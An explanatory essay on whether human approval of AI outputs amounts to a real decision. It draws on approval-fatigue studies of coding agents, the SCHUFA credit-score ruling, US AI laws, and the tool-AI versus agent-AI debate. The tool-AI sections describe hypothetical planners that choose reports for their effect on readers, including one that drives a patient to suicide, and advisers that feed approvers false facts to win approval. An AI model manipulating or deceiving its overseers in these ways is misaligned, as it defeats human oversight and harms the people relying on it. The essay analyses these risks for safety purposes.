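Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people refused much more often. Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the unrequested ones and still allowed 94% of the actions the task required. Thirty of them let the assistant phone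 the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling, and 22 refused to let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan's participants read plain descriptions of what each action would do and finished in a few minutes. That may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Seeing fewer approval requests did not make people stricter. Another group in Yan's study set general rules first and then saw about 11 requests instead of 18, but still approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it had to decide on.

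### What experience changes

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments on the code became 22% less frequent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise over the months of the study, so the reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general.

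Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than earned trust, because the reviewers seemed to put in less effort as well as approving more. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the study did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved, so either explanation could be right, or both.

Users of Claude Code also change how they supervise it as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy rather than neglect. Interrupting works well when a long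 task starts to go wrong, but it is little help with a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Forty-eight percent said they read permission requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Sixty-nine percent were less likely to allow deletion than other actions, and 23% said they would never allow it.

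### When a click is a decision

A click on "approve" is a decision if the user would have clicked differently had the request been bad. If the user would have approved whatever was on the screen, the click only delays the command by a second or two, and the output is a proposal in form only. The same person may do both in one afternoon, so we cannot classify an approval by looking at the button. (Whether the law treats a click as the person's own decision is a separate question.)

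Reading a command carefully may not be enough, because the user also needs to know what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the command line reads a bare "~" as that directory's name. A user could check such a command, see the right file name and approve it without realizing that it would delete the home directory.

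Even an expert cannot always tell from a command what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary command to build a program, which can run hidden code that reads the user's SSH key, a secret file used to log in to other computers. A user who approves the command may not know about that code. By contrast, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, perhaps because a plan describes the work in terms they can judge. They may also just want a different approach, so a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous.

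Clicking "Always Allow" also approves later commands of the same kind, which then run without being shown to the user. In a small study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used it just to make the requests go away. The click is real delegation if the user has thought about which commands to allow, but a user who only wanted to dismiss a message has hardly decided anything about the later commands.

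A defender of approval can reply that refusals may be rare and still worth having. Even Anthropic's testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. If the alternative is no check at all, some extra clicking prevents about one loss in seven, and that loss might be someone's only copy of their work. Refusals are also useful afterwards. Anthropic used actions its employees had refused to help test its automated check, and developers can train models on what people approve, though that creates other problems.

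This justifies continuing to ask for approval, even though the answers are unreliable. About six in seven dangerous commands still got through, and the testers did worst after many requests, which is normal for anyone who works with an agent all day. Asking less often about harmless commands might help, but Yan's results suggest that this won't be enough by itself.

When an agent proposes deleting something, one developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. This is slower, but it makes the command advice in the same sense as the friend's remark about the shares, because nothing is deleted until a person deletes it.

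## A credit score that a court ruled was a decision

A German lender turned down a loan application from a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that rates how likely people are to pay what they owe. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it would not disclose which facts had counted or how much, calling those details a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions about contracts.

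In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected the defence that a score is a proposal because SCHUFA could not grant or refuse a loan and a bank could still lend to someone with a low score.

Developers who approve a coding agent's bad command usually lose their own files. In lending, the approver works for the bank, but the applicant loses out and may never learn how much the score mattered.

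### How the court reached its ruling

A SCHUFA score is the probability that a person will do something, such as repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the others have.

OQ complained in 2018 to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a ban, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit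 consent.

The ban applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious enough effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU thought the word broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. To assess the effects, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is too low. It concluded that a score with such a "determining role" at the very least affects the applicant significantly.

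This argument combines features of two events. SCHUFA's calculation is automated, but it changes nothing for OQ by itself. The bank's refusal harms the applicant, but a person may have made it, so the whole process may not be fully automated. The court could combine the two because the bank's response was so predictable that the refusal looked like an effect of the score. If banks turned down only half of the people with low scores, the same calculation might not be a decision.

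Whether a score is a decision therefore depends on how the recipient uses it. SCHUFA might send the same score to two banks, one that follows it and one that treats it as one fact among many. The score would be a decision only at the first bank, and SCHUFA might not know which bank that was. Similarly, if the referee blew the whistle whenever Austin's spectator shouted "off-side", the players would soon treat the spectator's shout as the ruling.

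### The gap in protection

Someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" from whoever makes it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand this information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be the decision-maker. She might be able to demand it from the bank, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA arrived at a score. The CJEU wanted to avoid this gap, and thought that treating the score as mere preparation would also create a way around Article 22.

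The judges based their ruling partly on what would happen to people like OQ under the other reading, much as the Munich court later did with Google's AI summaries. The ruling is more about who owes the applicant an explanation than about who is to blame for the refusal, which is still the bank's act.

The CJEU did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law. A provision of German law on scoring might authorise what SCHUFA did. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court, which had serious doubts about that provision, to check whether it was a valid exception.

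The ruling may reach well beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner issued an opinion on the ruling's consequences for AI the same day, and noted that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions. A program that ranks job applicants could be in SCHUFA's position if the manager only interviews the top five.

### Three loan officers under other laws

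Suppose three loan officers, all with the authority to approve loans, each refuse an applicant with a low credit score and send the same letter. Adler refuses everyone below a cut-off without opening the file. Brandt reads the payslips and bank statements, works out that the applicant cannot afford the repayments, and would have refused whatever the score was. Conrad reads the file just as carefully, but the credit agency's report in it lists an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name.

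California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, apply to technology used to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, as quoted by CCIA (2026), a technology trade association. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, involvement requires a reviewer to understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it with any other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The rules therefore cover the bank's use of the score if its officers work like Adler, who does not analyse anything, but not if they work like Brandt or Conrad.

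An earlier draft of California's rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, and gave the example of a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The state's privacy agency dropped this part in 2025.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies systems rather than individual decisions, and it lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system that performs only a narrow procedural task may qualify. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and credit scoring of SCHUFA's kind is profiling. A system that produces such scores is therefore high-risk under the Act even if every officer who sees them works like Brandt. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August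 2026, but according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the EU's institutions reached a political agreement in May to delay the Act's implementation.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered systems that made a consequential decision, such as whether to grant a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making one. The state repealed that Act in May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers a system if it "materially influences" such a decision. The system's output must be more than a *de minimis* (trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or recommending. CCIA calls this a significantly lower threshold than California's.

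The old phrase "substantial factor" may return through rules the state's attorney general must adopt. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a *de minimis* factor. One covered only factors with a trifling or incidental impact. The other covered any factor that was not "a substantial factor", which would leave more uses of AI outside the law. The department chose the second definition in its October draft, according to Crenshaw (2026) in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a US Chamber of Commerce submission.

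The draft also contains a presumption that the score influenced the decision if the officer saw it and the outcome is consistent with it. The lender can rebut this with evidence that the officer independently reviewed other substantial information, that this information supported the outcome, and that the officer had the authority and understanding to decide based on it. The presumption applies to all three officers, but the bank could probably rebut it for Brandt and Conrad.

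Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because it catches an officer who agrees with the score on independent grounds. He is right that agreement alone cannot distinguish Adler from Brandt. Showing each of them the same file with a higher score could tell them apart, because Adler would approve the loan and Brandt would still refuse it. An applicant cannot run that experiment, but a lender can keep records, so it seems reasonable to put the burden on the lender. The August notice mentions a particularly useful record, a judgment the officer wrote down before seeing the system's output.

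Lenders asked for another way to rebut the presumption. AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, pointed out that in high-volume lending a documented rule, such as a minimum credit score, often settles the outcome without case-by-case human analysis. It wanted such rules to count as evidence against influence, and Crenshaw reports that the October draft accepts consistently applied cut-offs. This makes sense for a rule against lending to people who have recently been bankrupt, which would give the same result if no score existed, but much less sense for a minimum score. People chose the cut-off, but each applicant's score determines which side of it they fall on. A bank like Adler, which never makes an exception, has nothing left to decide about the individual applicant.

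Applicants in Colorado who are refused will be able to request "meaningful human review", to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. Many users of coding agents click through approvals out of habit, which would not meet this standard. Applicants will also be able to have false personal data corrected, though lenders need not correct the score.

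The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it is unclear when enforcement will begin. The AI company xAI sued over the earlier Act, and a federal court barred the attorney general from enforcing that Act or its replacement until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended in October.

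California's test and Colorado's draft both distinguish Adler from Brandt reasonably well, but neither distinguishes Brandt from Conrad. Brandt and Conrad both read the file, thought about it and had the authority to decide. But Conrad's applicant lost the loan because of the credit agency's mistake, and it is hard to see Conrad's refusal as independent of the agency in the way Brandt's was.

### How far an action stretches

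Philosophers have long argued about how much of what others do on a person's word counts as that person's own action. Joel Feinberg observed in *Action and Responsibility* (1965) that people can describe an action narrowly or broadly, much as a player squeezes or stretches an accordion, and he called this the accordion effect. If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who dies of a heart attack, one can say that Peter opened a door, that he startled Paul or that he killed him. Donald Davidson argued in *Agency* (1971) that such sentences all describe one action, and that the broader ones include more of its consequences.

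SCHUFA's work can likewise be described narrowly or broadly: it calculated a number, it gave a bank a reason to refuse OQ, or it kept her from getting a loan. SCHUFA preferred the narrowest description. The CJEU included the effect on OQ in its description of what SCHUFA had done, though it did not say that SCHUFA had refused the loan.

Davidson thought that only agents' actions extend to their consequences in this way. If a batter deliberately hits a ball through a window, the batter broke the window. The movement of the bat also caused the damage, but we don't say that the bat broke it. If Gubelmann is right that language models have no intentions, an AI's output is more like the movement of the bat, and its consequences can only belong to the actions of the people who built or used the system.

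The accordion effect sets no limit on which of an action's consequences can be described as part of the action. Without a limit, a friend who says "Sell the shares today" would count as having sold the shares once the owner follows the advice.

### When another person's choice breaks the chain

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person breaks the causal chain. Suppose one man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken, which catches fire. Just as the flames are about to die out, another man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not. They accepted that people can also be responsible for persuading someone to do harm, or for providing the opportunity, but they distinguished this from causing the harm.

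This principle fits Brandt well. He knew the applicant's finances, thought about them and refused, so the refusal belongs to him and his bank.

It may also protect SCHUFA in Adler's case. Nobody deceives Adler, and he knows that a score is only a probability. Hart and Honoré did not regard acts done out of duty as fully voluntary, so if the bank requires him to apply the cut-off, we should perhaps consider the managers who wrote the rule instead. But they also chose freely, and they work for the bank. People can rely on a thermometer in an informed way without knowing how it works, as long as they know how accurate it is, so SCHUFA's secrecy about its method does not necessarily mean that nobody at the bank was informed. On this view, SCHUFA was right that its partners made the decisions.

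Feinberg disagreed with Hart and Honoré, arguing in *Causing Voluntary Actions* that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and that the more predictable the act is, the less reason there is to think it breaks the causal chain. Adler's refusals are about as predictable as human behaviour can be. The Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse "in almost all cases" is also about predictability, so the CJEU's test is closer to Feinberg's view.

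Feinberg's view is also more useful for judging a safety plan. If approvers carry out nearly everything an AI recommends, its designers should expect its recommendations to take effect, and it hardly matters whether the approvers could have refused. A system can therefore start as an adviser and come close to making the decisions without any change to its software, just because people stop checking its advice.

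But predictability alone cannot be enough. An accountant who tells a company's directors that it is insolvent can be fairly sure they will stop trading, yet it would be odd to say the accountant closed the company. The directors can check the figures and would carry on if they found a mistake. Adler, by contrast, has not looked at anything that could show him a mistake.

### An approver who has been misinformed

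Conrad's refusal was free and deliberate but not informed. On Hart and Honoré's account, it therefore does not break the causal chain, and whoever put the wrong debt in the report can still be responsible.

Criminal law has a doctrine for the extreme version of this situation, in which someone uses an unwitting person, called an innocent agent, to commit a crime. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a woman who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby did not need any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old child later gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, just as if she had given the poison herself, even though she had not chosen the child who gave it.

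A credit agency that confuses two people with the same name intends no harm, unlike this mother. It is closer to Air Canada after the chatbot misinformed Moffatt, since a company can be liable for careless information without having acted through the person who relied on it. But Conrad's position is much the same whether the false entry is a mistake or a trick, because in both cases he does what a good loan officer would do if the report were true.

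This matters for advisory-only AI because the adviser often supplies the facts as well as the recommendation. If a system gave an approver false information to win approval, the approver would be very close to an innocent agent. Their authority to refuse would offer little protection, since nothing they saw would give them a reason to use it.

Reading the agency's report more slowly would not have helped Conrad either, because he needed facts from another source. He could have found the error by asking the applicant about the debt before refusing the loan. Colorado's standard for reviewing a refusal partly addresses this need, because it requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence where it is available. But under California's test, an officer could apparently count as involved while taking every fact from the agency that produced the score.

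## The planner that reports its plan instead of carrying it out

A credit score is about the simplest advice a machine can give, but a more capable system could work out a whole course of action and leave people to carry it out. Holden Karnofsky proposed building advanced AI this way when he introduced tool AI, and researchers argued about the proposal for the next decade.

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, were discussing the Singularity Institute, a small group that studied the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, thought highly of the institute, and Karnofsky was trying to evaluate it. Karnofsky suggested that if a computer could calculate what the world would look like after each possible action, its designers could have it report this information rather than act on it. In the emails that followed, he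 sketched a program that works roughly like this:

```
for each possible action:
    predict the outcome
    score the outcome
    remember the action if its score is the best so far
report(leading_action)
```

The user's request determines how the program scores outcomes, while the data and the list of actions to consider are fixed. The last line breaks the winning action into parts and displays what the program predicts at different times and under different assumptions, but no part of the program carries the action out.

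Karnofsky returned to the idea in a 2012 essay, which a LessWrong user reposted in part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He argued that a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but a tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery from such a program, because it does not choose what to display in order to raise a score.

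He told Tallinn that a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about the program itself.

Tallinn worried that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent by writing a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried the planner for what to do and carried out each answer. In his example, the program queried it for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone manages to connect the two, which he thought neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. The harness of a coding agent is a master program of this kind.

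### What a report has to leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered the essay in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He found no explanation in the sketch of how four parts would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, finding a plan and explaining it.

Finding a plan is harder than the loop suggests. Google Maps does not score every possible route, and no program could score every possible way to cure a disease. A planner has to search selectively, so the plan it finds depends on its search method as well as its goal. For example, some fast route-finding methods guarantee only that the route is no longer than a known multiple of the shortest one.

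The explanation is also harder than it looks. If someone asked the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn had to move, the full answer would be a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If a planner proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. (Programs such as AlphaFold 2 can now predict how many proteins fold, but then people are using one program to check another.)

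A readable report therefore has to leave out almost everything, and something must decide what to keep. In Yudkowsky's more formal version of this step, the program models the user and the world, predicts how well the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and picks an explanation on that basis. Explaining is then itself a choice among actions, which the program compares by their effects on a reader, or what Austin called perlocutionary effects.

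Yudkowsky concluded that "Just make suggestions" is "just more English". The phrase describes what people hope the program will do, but an engineer could not build a program from it.

### The cheapest way to be rid of a disease

To show what could go wrong, Yudkowsky adapted an example from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It gives this answer because it has predicted that the patient will read it and commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost.

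Suppose the designers wanted accuracy, so they score the program on whether what it tells the patient comes true. This answer scores almost perfectly, because the patient does die soon. But the report causes the death, and the patient might otherwise have lived for years.

Suppose instead that the designers cared only about a good outcome, whatever the patient believes. A false report then scores as well as a true one if it has the right result. A patient who is afraid of surgery might read that the operation is painless, agree to it and recover. But the false report helps the patient only if the program's definition of a good outcome matches the patient's. If the designers defined it as "no disease, at the lowest cost", the report that leads to suicide would again score highest.

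If the program scores the patient's happiness, the highest-scoring report may be one that persuades the patient to take drugs, because a permanently euphoric patient would score well even if the disease went untreated.

Designers could combine these goals by asking for a true report and a patient who ends up alive, healthy and content. That would rule out all of these answers. Yudkowsky also did not say that any particular failure was certain. But each goal sounds sensible until someone works out which report would score highest, so designers would need to check a combined goal in the same way.

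### Scoring the plan or scoring the display

In these examples, the program predicts what the patient will do after reading the report. Karnofsky's program could instead score the possible actions and display the highest-scoring one without evaluating the effect of displaying it.

Suppose a driver who hates motorways can get home in 30 minutes by motorway or 35 by the main road. If the program shows the motorway, the driver will ignore it and spend 50 minutes on back streets. A program that scores routes shows the motorway anyway, because it is the faster route. A program that scores displays shows the main road, because the driver will then get home in 35 minutes instead of 50. Scoring displays works better for this driver, but it is selection for effect, the same method that produced the report that led to the patient's death.

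A comment on the repost of Karnofsky's essay points out that his code is ambiguous. The code calls a function that predicts an outcome, but it doesn't specify whether the function predicts what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program outputs that action. A designer who wants a tool has to make sure the function predicts what happens if people carry out the action.

Karnofsky made a similar point in a comment on Yudkowsky's reply. He described a planner that uses one fixed procedure to print its plan and another to answer users' questions, neither designed to maximise anything. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until its plans looked safe and desirable, and then carry one out by other means. Yudkowsky found it hard to see how a program with an alien way of planning could tell people what to do without reasoning about what they would understand.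 He did not rule out a fixed procedure for translating its plans, but thought it would at least be hard to create.

A fixed display works in Google Maps because a route already makes sense as a line on a map. The less a plan resembles what people would have thought of, the less they learn from a fixed display. That strengthens the case for letting the program adapt its explanations to the reader, but then it is again selecting its output for its effect on the reader. Adjusting the program until people like its plans can lead to the same selection more slowly, because people keep the versions whose plans they approve of.

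Yudkowsky also admits in his reply that he had thought a lot about what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

### Plans that people only read

The subject came up again in September 2021, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated AI safety with Yudkowsky in an online chat. Ngo suggested a system that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans that people see. If a superintelligent program designed microscopic machines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and having a person read them and retype them into an email.

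The person retyping the sequences is in much the same position as Adler, the loan officer who applies a cut-off without opening the file. They could both refuse, but they haven't looked at anything that would give them a reason to.

Ngo then described a planner that takes any situation and goal, including made-up ones, and returns a plan. It reasons about how to achieve goals without trying to achieve any itself. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But if someone gave it a description of the real world, it would produce plans for the real world without any change to its internal workings.

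Nate Soares, the moderator, said that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan that would work and executing it. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but replied that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the dangerous system. That line would do the job of Tallinn's master program. Leaving it out protects people if nobody wants to connect the planner, but does little to stop someone who does.

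Ngo also asked about systems that give only short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky answered with a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", which is very safe but useless. He thinks the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find a plan. A system that can find a very difficult plan must understand many complicated things about the world, and its plan could be very dangerous if it aims at anything other than what people hoped for.

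*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, explains why this could matter even if the system never acts. Wentworth argues that if every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most plans near the top would involve acquiring resources and power, which help with almost any goal. He also argues that most ways of acquiring them are bad for people. Someone could inspect the plans and reject the bad ones, but might have to read a great many before finding a good one, and might not be able to tell good plans from bad ones.

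Ngo pointed out in a comment that the same argument could be made about beating a grandmaster at chess, where it clearly fails. The argument therefore needs an explanation of which tasks are hard enough for it to apply, and why curing cancer is one of them. Ngo hoped that the first systems to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking power. Wentworth's argument does not rule that out, because it is about the possible plans rather than the systems people are likely to build first.

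### What approval adds

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed a summary of that debate that Shah had drafted for a newsletter. Yudkowsky commented that having people carry out the plans is not a significant improvement if the plans are powerful enough to save the world. He added that if the plans are too weak to have consequences bigger than humans could achieve on their own, the AI would make no more strategic difference than a rock.

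Yudkowsky used "saving the world" to mean an act drastic enough to stop other people from building an AI that destroys it. By that standard, a planner that finds better drugs is weak. Someone less pessimistic can value many plans that fall short of this standard, from driving routes to drug trials. Yudkowsky's dilemma is only as strong as his claim that no such plan would be enough.

Shah thought that having people carry out an AI's plans would help even if the plans were powerful. If a system only states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people executing it to realise it will lead to an outcome they don't want. An agent that carries out its own plans doesn't face this obstacle. Having people carry out the plans doesn't solve the problem, but it raises the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. Shah thought there was a real chance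 that this and similar measures would prevent extinction until AI was capable enough to help with the drastic act Yudkowsky had in mind.

This answers fairly precisely the question Yudkowsky left open in 2012. Approval adds a test that a harmful plan must pass, but how hard the test is depends on the approver. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, and Conrad read carefully but did not discover that the debt was false. Even a simple plan can get past people who barely read it or who get all their facts from the planner.

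A plan can also be too long for a human to check. Yudkowsky gave Shah the example of megabytes of instructions for laying trillions of atoms in place. An approver could read only a summary, so how the program writes summaries would matter as much as the plan. Shah's argument works better for a plan that people carry out over several months in steps they understand, because they can stop when something happens that the planner did not predict.

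### A rule about pixels

Even if reporting a plan is only somewhat safer than executing it, a ban on executing plans might be useful because outsiders could check whether developers obey it. Steve Byrnes proposed in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) that artificial general intelligences should not be allowed to "do anything except output pixels onto a screen".

Byrnes compared this with rules that would let an AI act as long as its impact was low enough. Inspectors would have to argue about what counts as low enough under those rules, whereas they could at least hope to verify that a system only displays things. He also thought it would probably be harder to turn an oracle into an agent than to remove the restraints from an existing agent, since a rogue employee might only have to delete the code that makes the agent ask permission.

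In his proposal, Byrnes made the strong assumption that engineers had already built oracles that always give honest and non-manipulative answers. He thought the rule would be hard to enforce and would need other safeguards. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post has some errors and does not reflect his current thinking.

One commenter objected that no AI can change only pixels, because it also changes the voltages in its transistors and the activity in the reader's brain. An inspector can reasonably ignore the voltages, but the effect on the reader is the main thing a safety rule has to address. Another commenter warned that people can technically remain in the loop without making much difference.

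Byrnes's rule separates words from deeds, and it is relatively easy to check because it ignores what the reader does. An inspector could confirm that a planner only draws on a screen without learning whether anyone thinks about what appears there. There might be no human reader, if a camera passes the screen's contents to a program that carries them out. A rule requiring a real human decision would also have to cover what happens in front of the screen, which is much harder to inspect.

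### The pressure to connect the planner

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that people will not be content with tools, because agents are more useful. Drivers, for example, would rather reach their destination without driving than get good directions from Google Maps.

Waiting for a person also becomes a greater disadvantage as software gets faster. Suppose a trading decision takes the software one second and the person who approves it another second. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If the software later needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person cuts the time from 1.1 seconds to 0.1, which is eleven times as fast. Tallinn had suggested in 2011 that competing groups would be under pressure to reduce the time their planners spent waiting for people.

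The delay might be worthwhile if people caught enough mistakes. Gwern's counterexample is "advanced chess", in which people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs but still contributed a lot by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided who won. But everyone in chess agrees on the goal. Elsewhere, a person who cannot make a plan more likely to succeed may still notice that it would achieve the wrong thing.

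Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose what to examine, which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. But some of the choices Gwern counts as actions, such as concentrating on one part of an image, happen inside the computation, so a system could make them and still obey Byrnes's rule. It could not run experiments or operate other software.

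Byrnes argued that competition does not make oracles pointless. A more powerful and less safe design will always tempt people, he said, so they will have to agree to stop somewhere and might as well stop at oracles.

In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that every application he knew of worked essentially like Google Maps. Yudkowsky disagreed at the time, pointing to trading programs, factory robots and cars that adjust their own fuel mixture. Coding agents have since developed much as Gwern predicted. Many users now let them run commands without approving each one, so connecting the planner to execution turned out to be both easy and tempting. But Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate planning from execution, since the same agent can work with or without approval.

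## The same advice in two wordings

A planner that only reports its plan still has to put it into words, and two accurate reports of the same plan can lead people to opposite decisions. The best-known demonstration is Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The two psychologists asked university students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

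One group of 152 people read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose Program A. Another group of 155 people read that 400 people would die under Program C, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose Program C.

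Programs A and C are the same, because if 200 of the 600 people live, the other 400 die. Programs B and D are also the same gamble. But support for the certain outcome was 50 percentage points lower in the second group. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the wording determined the choice for at least half of the participants.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. "Saved" suggests a starting point at which everyone dies, and "die" suggests one at which everyone lives. Each additional life saved or lost matters a little less to people than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore seems better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

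An adviser describing the programme can give the number of people saved, the number who die, or both, but if it gives both, it has to put one first. It could also leave the numbers out, but then the reader would know less.

### How well the effect has held up

Later researchers have repeated the experiment many times and usually found a smaller effect. In *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on the crowd-work site MTurk chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 41.0% when they read about deaths. On another panel the figures were 63.7% and 37.1%.

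Some psychologists doubt that the two descriptions state the same facts. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die. On that reading, Program A is better than Program C, and it makes sense to prefer it.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) tested fuller descriptions of the options on 1,697 American adults, using scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wordings, participants chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the text described gains and 47.5% when it described losses. When every option stated both the gains and the losses, such as how many people would be saved and how many would not, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%. Incomplete descriptions account for more than half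 of the effect, but a gap of about ten points remains when readers have all the numbers.

In classic decision theory, a rational person makes the same choice whichever of two equivalent descriptions they read. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, argues that framing effects show how adaptive human judgment is, not simply that people are irrational. People often choose their words for a reason, so listeners who treat the wording as a hint will often be right. Doing so is riskier with a machine whose wording may have no reason behind it, or a reason the reader would not like.

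### Order and defaults

An adviser who offers two options must also put one first. DeKay notes that listing the certain option first sometimes makes framing effects larger, so he randomized the order. He found the framing effect in both orders.

Someone must also decide what happens if the approver does nothing. A plan might go ahead on Friday unless somebody objects, or lapse on Friday unless somebody approves it. An official who never opens the message accepts the plan in the first case and rejects it in the second. The institution can set this default itself instead of leaving it to the adviser, and it can shuffle the options before anyone sees them. It is harder to take the wording away from the system that writes the advice.

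### Wording in advice from machines

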